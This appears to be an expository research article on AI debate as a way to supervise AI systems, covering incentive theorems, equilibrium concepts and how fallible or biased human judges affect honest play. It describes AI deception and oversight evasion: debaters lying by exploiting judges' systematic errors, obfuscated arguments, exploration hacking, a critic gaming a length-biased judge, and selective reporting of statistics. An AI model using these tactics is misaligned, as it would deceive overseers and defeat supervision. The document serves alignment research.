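# Incentive guarantees of debate protocols when human judges are not fully rational

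## Debate as a game, and the guarantee it is meant to give

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question in front of a human judge. The judge's verdict sets their rewards, and the winner gains what the loser loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since proved several incentive guarantees for it, which are theorems that debaters who care only about reward will give correct answers, provided that the judge behaves as the theorem assumes. People do not always behave that way, because they run out of time, hold mistaken beliefs, or want something other than a correct verdict, such as to get back at a debater who seemed unfair. How much of a guarantee still holds with such a judge depends on the details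 of the game.

### Why two systems

When no automatic test exists for a task, developers can have people score a system's output and reward the system for high scores. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent doing quantitative social science research. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly, and an expert who missed the selective reporting would still reward the agent.

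A single AI adviser that argues for its own answer can still have an incentive to name a false one. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models an agent that knows the truth and earns its reward when the person adopts the answer it names. If the truth is surprising and the evidence for it cannot outweigh what the person already expected, the agent does better to name the expected answer, unless it cares about the person's accuracy at least as much as about its own success.

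Debate adds a second system with similar abilities and the opposite interest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this might go for a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other reviews it and claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes what one step, a call to an outside library, does. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The dispute is now about a version number, which the judge can look up quickly without understanding the rest of the code. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) stress in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge only has to adjudicate, not solve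 the problem.

### The 2018 proposal

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reviews the question, answers and statements and decides who won, following an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning. In one variant, the judge gives the first debater a score between −1 and 1, and the second debater gets the negative of that score.

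Each debater chooses what to argue for, unlike in school debating or in court, where someone can be assigned to the wrong side. The debates are mainly for training. Once a system has learned to play well, it can state its answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge has heard very little of what there is to say about Alaska and Bali (nothing about beaches or prices), and the proposal does not require more. All the possible arguments and counterarguments form a huge tree, and one debate follows a single path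 through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong, because a strong debater with a better reply available would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can count the score at the end of a professional game and learn who probably plays better, without understanding the moves.

The guarantee depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" does not claim to have proved this for people, and it treats whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

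### A small debate, worked from the end

A toy example shows how a refutation can keep a debater honest even if nobody states it. The question is whether a change to a program is safe to install. The change is unsafe because it needs a function missing from the installed version of a library. Alice answers first, and Bob may accept her answer or object. The judge cannot read the code but can read a version number. If a debater points to the number, the judge looks it up and rules for the side it supports. Otherwise the judge sides with whoever spoke last without being answered. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

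| Alice's answer | What follows | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ("unsafe") | Bob accepts | +1 | −1 |
| True | Bob objects; Alice points to the version number | +1 | −1 |
| True | Bob objects; Alice lets the objection stand | −1 | +1 |
| False ("safe") | Bob accepts | +1 | −1 |
| False | Bob objects; Alice withdraws | −1 | +1 |
| False | Bob objects; Alice insists; Bob points to the version number | −1 | +1 |
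| False | Bob objects; Alice insists; Bob lets it stand | +1 | −1 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting at the last decision and working towards the first. Bob makes the last decision, after Alice has lied, heard his objection and insisted. Pointing to the version number gives him +1 and silence gives him −1, so he points. One move earlier, Alice can withdraw or insist, and she loses either way. One move before that, Bob gets +1 by objecting to the lie and −1 by accepting it, so he objects. Alice therefore gets −1 if she lies. She tells the truth because that gives her +1, since she can meet any objection by pointing to the version number.

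Bob's final rebuttal is an *off-path move*, meaning that equilibrium play never reaches it. Alice is honest because she expects that Bob would make this rebuttal if she lied, and that the judge would respond to it properly. Someone who watched a thousand of these debates, with Bob accepting each true answer, would see only correct verdicts and learn nothing about what the judge does when a debater exposes a lie.

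The equilibrium concepts in the theory of debate differ in what they require of such unused moves. A strategy is a full plan, with a choice for every situation that could arise, and in a *Nash equilibrium* each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The toy game has one Nash equilibrium in which Alice tells the truth and Bob would refute any lie, and another in which Alice tells the truth and Bob would accept anything she said. Both are equilibria because Alice already gets +1 and can't gain by lying, even if Bob would accept the lie, while Bob loses to a truthful Alice whatever he plans.

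A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out the lax Bob. It requires every player's plan to be optimal from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, and Bob's best choice after a lie is to object. Sornwanee adopts this concept for debates between very capable systems, arguing that it does not require especially complex reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute suggests in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, that the concept may be too narrow for AI systems that can credibly commit in advance.

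A *dominant strategy* is one that is best whatever the other player does. Alice's is to tell the truth and point to the version number if Bob objects. This always earns her +1, so she doesn't need to predict what Bob will do. Once Alice has told the truth, Bob loses if he accepts, so he risks nothing by objecting. Payoffs of +1 and −1 alone therefore don't deter unfounded challenges. A designer has to add a penalty to deter them, and the arbitration mechanisms that economists have tested use fines.

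The weaker *Stackelberg condition* requires only that, for each strategy the first player commits to, the second has a winning reply, which may differ from one strategy to another. Suppose the fault could be in either of two libraries. Alice decides which, and Bob, who cannot tell, may have the judge look up only one version number. If Alice always hides the fault in the same library, Bob wins by naming that library, but no single plan of his beats both of her possible strategies, so he has to learn how she lies. If Alice picked at random, Bob would catch half her lies, and she would still do worse than by telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee of this weaker kind, in which they can construct Bob's winning strategy only once Alice's is fixed. Li and colleagues replace it with a guarantee based on dominant strategies for the same class of problems, and they argue that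 training towards a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice.

### What the guarantee leaves open

An incentive guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, debaters who maximise reward give the correct answer. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard, a protocol succeeds if the answering debater is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium of the game the protocol creates. The toy game meets this standard because Alice tells the truth in all its Nash equilibria, including the one in which Bob is lax.

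The guarantee is about equilibria, and training may not reach one. When OpenAI announced *AI safety via debate* (2018), it conceded that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, had worked well for Go but was not theoretically guaranteed to reach optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to refute, forget how to refute them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Bob's laxness in the earlier example likewise does no harm until Alice tests him. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium as a separate one that needs its own evidence. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces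 them. They say nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

A guarantee about debate is different from a claim that the judge is usually right, as the 2018 paper's own experiment shows. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed in advance to a digit and took turns revealing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, so debate can produce good results even with a poor judge. But while the errors on random pixels were scattered, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, which were easy to fake. Debaters who play to win look for cases where the judge fails, and its average accuracy on ordinary material is a poor guide to its accuracy in those cases.

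Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish random errors, which they expect to average out over training, from systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of claim and do not average out. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn that an experiment measuring judges with randomly chosen debaters might show honesty winning even though practised debaters would learn to lie successfully.

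An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that a debater can learn to maximise its reward even when the assumption about the judge fails. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. The larger benefit was that accuracy held up as training continued, whereas it fell without a critic. But in early runs with no limit on the critic's length, the critic wrote more and more and came to win on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players, as they did with a limit of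 up to 150 words.

### Three ways to fall short of the ideal judge

In most of the theory, the judge is not a player. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, treat debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters and suggest viewing the judge as a parameter that fixes the game's rules and payoffs. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it cannot represent a judge who has their own preferences, and it can hide that real judges depart from the ideal for quite different reasons.

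One reason is limited computation, meaning that the judge lacks the time, memory or training to follow the whole argument. Debate is designed to cope with this limit, and the complexity theorems show how far it succeeds. In the toy game, Alice was honest even though the judge could not read the code. According to the UK AISI agenda, much work on alignment models bounded rationality as computational constraints. The agenda includes the question of whether other models of bounded rationality would lead to different equilibria in debate.

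A judge may also want the right verdict but reach the wrong one because of mistaken beliefs. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Sornwanee models a different error. His judge wants only to be right and picks the answer that seems most probable, but ignores the fact that debaters select the evidence they show. In one version of the model, the truth has a slight advantage in evidence and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. In equilibrium, the debaters all answer correctly if their number is even and falsely if it is odd.

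In the toy game, a single false belief is enough to make lying Alice's better strategy. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that someone updated the library last week, and so dismisses the version number as out of date. Bob can then object to a true answer and win, because Alice's only evidence no longer counts. If she lies and insists, Bob cannot rebut her. Alice therefore gets −1 for the true answer and +1 for the lie.

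The remaining departure concerns what the judge wants. A judge might read the version number, understand that Alice lied, and still rule against Bob because his objection seemed hostile. If this judge punishes every objection, Alice gets +1 whether her answer is true or false. Telling the truth no longer does worse than lying, as it did with the misinformed judge, but Alice has no reason to prefer it, and even the smallest private benefit from lying would lead her to lie. A judge who recognises the lie but cannot bring themselves to impose the penalty has a similar effect.

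Such a judge may still be rational in the economist's sense, which requires that people have consistent preferences and act on them sensibly given what they believe, but does not dictate what they should prefer. People who show reciprocity will give something up to reward acts they see as kind or to punish acts they see as unkind, and they may do so deliberately, consistently and with full knowledge of the facts. A guarantee that assumes the judge wants only the correct verdict can therefore fail even when the judge is rational in this sense. More time or better evidence would not help in the example above, because the judge already knows that Alice lied.

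## What the main theorems prove and what they assume about the judge

Between 2018 and 2026, researchers proved four main incentive guarantees for debate. Each applies to its own protocol, meaning the exact rules for who speaks, what they may say and how the verdict is determined. The later theorems require far less of the debaters than the first, but their assumptions about the judge have hardly changed.

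### A judge that is an algorithm

To be able to prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and outputs one bit, for true or false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

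Which questions such a judge can settle depends on how many turns the debaters take. On its own, H can answer only questions that are feasible to compute. If Alice may show it one piece of evidence, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed Sudoku. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob says next. Every further turn adds another layer of this kind. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

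Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example, and a small case shows the steps. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. The rules make her split her count between the two halves of the range, so she claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits her three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob points to 13–16. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob points to 15–16, and Alice has to say that 15 is the prime. The judge checks 15, finds it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge only had to add a few small numbers and test one. Each halving takes one round, so 40 rounds are enough for a range of about a trillion numbers.

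The theorem is about optimal play. The game is zero-sum and both debaters see every move, so backward induction works as it did in the toy game about the software library. In every Nash equilibrium, the debater with a winning strategy wins. Alice does best by giving the right count at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

The theorem proves that for each problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Whoever sets up the debate builds this judge to fit the problem, and the judge makes no mistakes. The theorem does not establish which problems a given judge, let alone a given person, could settle. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

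### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The first serious problem found with this theorem was that it assumes computing power that real debaters often lack. Bob can always say which half of Alice's count is false because he is able to recount both halves.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people over physics puzzles, which a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. One puzzle asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often avoided being caught by ignoring questions or pretending not to understand them. When the team made the debaters narrow the dispute to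 one sub-claim per round, the dishonest debater used ambiguous wording and claimed to have meant whatever was convenient.

The team's remedy was *cross-examination*. A debater can question copies of its opponent from earlier in the debate, and the copies cannot coordinate their answers. If the answers conflict, the debater quotes them to the judge. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, and Barnes and colleagues thought it helped in practice too. It did not help with arguments too big for either debater to understand. A dishonest debater could present a huge argument with a small flaw. If the honest debater knew there was a flaw but could not say where, the rules treated the argument as sound. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

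The standard example also uses prime numbers. It starts with a very large number that is the product of two random primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that the number is not prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. (The security of RSA encryption depends on this.) Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one interval, but he can't tell which. If he picks one at random, Alice divides it again, and he has to guess again. With q intervals per round and d rounds, random guessing leaves Bob with an advantage of only about 1 in q^d, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

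The judge does nothing wrong in this example. Anyone with suitable software could check a factor if Bob produced one, but he cannot. The lie is therefore easier to tell than to refute, which is the opposite of what debate requires.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument. The task is a set of instructions in ordinary language, which Alice carries out step by step. In the simplest protocol, she outputs the complete record, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a false step by following the instructions himself. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs work proportional to T log T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge answers a constant number of questions,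 however long the task is. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these limits on the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

In this theorem, human judgment is an *oracle*, a function that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can see. The judge consults the oracle by asking actual people, and a debater consults it by predicting what people would say. The model assumes that debaters can predict this accurately, although they may lie about it. The oracle's answers also define what is correct, so the model cannot represent a question that people would get wrong.

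The black box is also why there are two debaters. In a classical result of complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a limited verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof relies on an exact mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgment, and the result fails once the computation can consult a black box, or oracle. A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when an oracle is added. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The 2018 and 2024 theorems both relativise.

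People disagree, so the main theorem of the 2024 paper allows the oracle's answers to be random. Each query amounts to asking a randomly chosen person for their judgment. In each round, Alice states the probability that the next step's outcome is "yes". The two debaters then jointly produce a random number that neither controls, and this number and Alice's probability determine the outcome. Bob can stop the debate in any round to dispute her probability. The judge then asks many people the question, and Alice loses if the share who answer "yes" is too far from the probability she stated. If Bob never stops the debate, its result is the outcome of the last step.

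Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would judge the study flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them judge it flawed. The protocol tests how well Alice predicts the raters' judgments, but it doesn't test whether those judgments are correct.

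Over T steps, errors of about 1/T in each of these probabilities can add up to a substantial change in the final result. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if each answer's probability shifts by at most some amount, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than K times that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare taking an average, which meets this condition easily, with asking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a question and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The share of "yes" answers hardly changes, but the odd-or-even result is wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a fragile statistic.

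Under the Lipschitz condition, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, and repeated debates can raise this probability. The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K², however long the task. The constant of proportionality is large. For K = 1, the protocol as written requires Alice's figure to differ from the raters' by less than 1/600, and checking this takes about 20 million answers to a single question. The theorem is mainly about how the number of answers grows, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

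The honest debater has one strategy that works against every opponent, but the argument it requires can be very long. Alice has to write out every step in a form that people could judge, which for a large program would mean fully documenting each piece of code. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that only an AI could judge is short. A protocol that used the short version as a guide and checked only part of the long one would have to break claims into sub-claims again, which would reintroduce the problem of obfuscated arguments.

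### Probabilities in place of refutations

In *prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 protocol, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice (the prover) breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob (the estimator) estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate moves to that sub-claim, which she breaks down in turn. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining question.

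Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same amount. His error is the difference between his estimate and the human answer in the last round, or his own later estimates in earlier rounds. For example, if Bob gives a claim a probability of 80% but his estimates for its sub-claims imply 60%, Alice earns the reward if she said that 80% was too high.

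Suppose Alice tries to obfuscate by offering ten sub-claims, one of them false, when neither debater can tell which. She can't gain from the flaw because she can't locate it herself. Bob gives each sub-claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

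An honest Alice also needs protection from a dishonest Bob, who might give a very wrong probability for the main claim and hide the discrepancy by spreading it thinly over many sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the argument to have a property called *ρ-stability*. Suppose the correct answer to each sub-claim is changed at random with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, for every ε and however the changes are correlated. A small ρ therefore limits how much small errors in the evidence can affect the conclusion. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the separate probability of each sub-claim.

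The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round. An honest Alice follows Bob's largest error downwards, and she gains more when it is exposed than she lost earlier. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues sum the rewards over all rounds, most of the terms cancel, leaving Bob with a net loss proportional to his initial error.

The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims and gives a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If she answers only a fraction s of questions correctly, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to s/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error term. It follows that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she moves first, where ε depends on how closely the theorem's conditions hold. The difference in reward is small: with ρ = 4 and three rounds, Alice earns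 about 0.0039 if she is always right and about 0.0035 if she is right 90% of the time, while a single final-round reward can approach 1. Trainers would need to run on the order of ρ^d debates to see a useful signal, which is still far fewer than q^d when ρ is much smaller than q.

The guarantee is only of the weaker, Stackelberg type because of the second half of the theorem. The proof constructs Bob by starting with uninformed estimates and correcting them wherever Alice's strategy distinguishes them from the truth, until, after a limited number of corrections, it no longer can. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each step requires the true answers, so it shows only that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists once Alice's strategy is fixed. His size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims Alice offers per round, so she can offer only a few at a time. Surveying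 99 papers in a single step would make this factor 2^297. In practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to a best reply to her current strategy.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. An honest Alice needs a stable argument, but Bob can beat a dishonest Alice without that requirement. The protocol therefore rejects true claims for which Alice can find only fragile arguments.

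### Arguments that a random check can test

Li and colleagues kept the division into sub-claims but found a task for Bob that he can do without fitting his strategy to Alice's. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule that says how the answers to sub-claims determine the answer to a claim. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If her answers don't imply her answer to the claim, she loses.
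2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the rule, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

After d rounds, the judge answers the one remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's; otherwise Bob wins.

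Li and colleagues use the example of a literature survey. Alice wants to show that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice claims that two thirds of the papers meet this condition, but fewer than half do. She must therefore have misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers (two thirds minus a half), all among the two thirds she cites. If Bob picks one of her cited papers at random, without suspecting any in particular, he finds a misdescribed one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Ten independent picks would all miss with a probability of less than 6%.

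Bob's chances depend on how large a majority Alice claims. With 99 papers in the field, the figures are:

| Papers Alice cites as support | Fewest false citations if she is wrong overall | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |

If Alice claims a bare majority of 50 papers, one false citation is enough to mislead everyone, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and he then wins without showing that any paper is false. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because an argument made of uncertain human judgments should not depend on every one of them being right.

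The measure in the last column is *fractional block sensitivity*. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. In the survey with 66 citations, any 17 of the cited papers form one. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight Bob can give the sub-claims while every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1. Here each cited paper gets 1/17 and the others get 0, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights.

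This works for any agreed rule. If Alice's conclusion is false, she must have answered some sub-claims wrongly. Reversing those answers would give the correct conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block and have a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, because otherwise she would have lost already. Bob therefore picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend it in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

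For ρ = 4 and d = 3, a single run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 runs would catch one with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, the full tree would end in almost a million questions. But the method gains nothing when a conclusion needs every sub-claim to be true. A mathematical proof with 99 steps, for example, has a sensitivity of 99 because one false step invalidates the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and keep debate for the less precise ones. Their stability condition is equivalent to a limit on block sensitivity, so the 2025 and 2026 protocols handle the same class of problems.

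If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she wins whatever Bob does. If she gives a false answer, Bob follows the same recipe whatever her strategy. Li and colleagues therefore describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Bob, this is only approximately true, and only over many runs. In a single run, if Bob happened to know which paper was false, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random. But after enough runs, Bob catches a false answer almost every time by following the recipe, and no other strategy could do much better. The guarantee also holds for each question individually, whereas the 2025 theorem covers only the average.

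### Why a better protocol needs to know more about the judge

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for this class of problems while human judgment remains a black box. The result holds even when the judge has an honest Bob to help and can see the whole tree of sub-claims. It assumes that every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, the judge and Bob together then need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries to the oracle. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 5% error rate, that is 58 queries. The count includes both questions put to people and Bob's predictions of what people would say.

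Suppose two populations of judges agree on almost every question but differ on a few at the bottom of the tree, which are enough to reverse the conclusion. Someone who asks only a handful of questions will probably miss all of these few, and so can't tell which population is judging. The black-box model allows either population because it assumes no pattern in people's answers. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress will have to relax the black-box assumption. They doubt that classical methods will help, since these would require something like reading the code that implements human judgment.

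Chen, Kalai and Xi drop the second debater because they doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. They still model human judgment as an oracle. A single prover can't handle every computation that consults an oracle, but they show that one is enough when changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. They argue that this condition is natural for human judgment, since people make mistakes and a result that depended on every answer would not mean much. According to Li and colleagues, the condition is a special case of limited block sensitivity.

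### The same judge under every equilibrium concept

A guarantee based on dominant strategies is better for the debaters than a Stackelberg guarantee because Bob no longer has to learn how a particular Alice lies. He needs to know only the agreed rule and the sub-claims in front of him, and an honest Alice needs to know nothing about him.

A strategy is dominant relative to the payoffs, which come from the judge's answers, so none of this makes the judge more reliable. The proof of the 2026 theorem would still hold if another oracle replaced the original one, but "honest" would then mean agreeing with the new oracle. If people would wrongly accept a flawed paper as sound, it counts as sound under the theorem, and Alice wins if she cites it and the debate reaches it.

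An oracle's answer also depends only on the question, not on which debater raised the point, how hostile the objection sounded or how the verdict will affect the loser. The algorithm in the 2018 theorem reads the whole debate and so could in principle react to such things, but whoever sets up the debate chooses one that doesn't. After the judge answers, the rules assign the rewards automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to impose a loss. None of the four models therefore covers a judge who knows that Alice lied but rules against Bob because of his manner, or one who can't bring themselves to penalise her.

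The 2024 paper acknowledges that human judgment is fallible in many ways but leaves open whether its results extend to an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. The table lists each theorem's assumptions.

| Protocol | What stands in for the judge | What the theorem assumes about it | What honest play achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | A polynomial-time algorithm that reads the whole debate | Someone can choose it to fit the problem, and it makes no mistakes | Wins under optimal play, if both debaters have unlimited computing power |
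| Doubly-efficient debate (2024), fixed answers | An oracle with one answer to each question | Its answers define which steps are correct, and people could in principle have checked every step | Wins against any opponent |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2024), varying answers | An oracle that answers at random, with a fixed probability for each question | Each answer is independent of the others, and small shifts in the probabilities hardly affect the result | Wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent |
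| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | An oracle with one answer to each question | Its answer in the last round is correct by definition | Earns Alice more on average than lying does, if Bob's strategy is a good reply to hers |
| Block-sensitivity debate (2026) | An oracle with one answer to each question | Its answer to the last sub-claim is correct by definition, and people can easily verify the rule that links sub-claims to claims | Wins every time for Alice if she has a suitable argument; catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d per run for Bob |

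## Judges who make mistakes

In the main theorems, the judge's answers are correct by definition or by design. Real judges sometimes reject a true claim or accept a false one. Whether debaters still have an incentive to be honest depends on how often judges make each mistake and on who decides which claims the judges see.

### When honesty still pays

Suppose a debate has come down to one final claim by Alice, which the judge accepts or rejects. Let q be the probability that the judge rejects the claim if it is false, and f the probability that the judge rejects it if it is true. A perfect judge has q = 1 and f = 0. Alice scores +1 if the judge accepts and −1 otherwise, so her average score is 1 − 2f if she tells the truth and 1 − 2q if she lies, a difference of 2(q − f). Honesty is therefore her best reply whenever q exceeds f, even slightly, unless lying gains her something else that outweighs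 this difference.

Independent errors shrink this advantage but do not reverse it. The truth is worth 2 more than a lie with a perfect judge, 1.6 more if the judge misjudges 10% of claims at random (q = 0.9 and f = 0.1), and 0.4 more at an error rate of 40%. The errors mainly slow training, because luck decides more of the verdicts. A developer would need about 43 times as many debates at 40% as at 10% to measure Alice's advantage with the same relative precision. Using several judges reduces the error rate. If 11 judges each err independently 30% of the time, their majority errs about 8% of the time.

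Systematic errors can make lying the better strategy. In the toy game about the software library, the judge who wrongly thought the version number was out of date rejected Alice's true answer and accepted her lie. That makes f = 1 and q = 0, so lying is worth 2 more than telling the truth. Adding judges doesn't help if they share the mistake. If 70% of people hold the same false belief, a majority of 11 judges will be wrong about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a single judge.

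*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and fallacies moved people's verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, which was sometimes the wrong side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which systematic errors by judges let dishonest debaters win, a risk that diverse juries may reduce.

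A bias can also remove the incentive without reversing it. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic eventually won on almost every problem, so q and f must both have been close to 1. The model that wrote the solutions then gained almost nothing by being right.

### The claim that reaches the judge

An average error rate can be misleading when a debater chooses what the judge sees. Suppose false claims come in ten equally common kinds. The judge rejects nine kinds 95% of the time, the tenth kind 5% of the time, and true claims 10% of the time. For a randomly chosen false claim, q is 86%, far above f. But Alice wins 95% of her debates if she always tells the tenth kind of lie, and only 90% if she tells the truth.

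If the rules let Bob choose which sub-claim to debate next, he can also exploit the judge's errors by steering an honest Alice towards the true claim that the judge is most likely to reject. To be sure that honesty is Alice's best strategy, a designer needs q for the false claim the judge handles worst to exceed f for the true claim the judge handles worst. Training rewards debaters for finding these claims. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that do alignment research: optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

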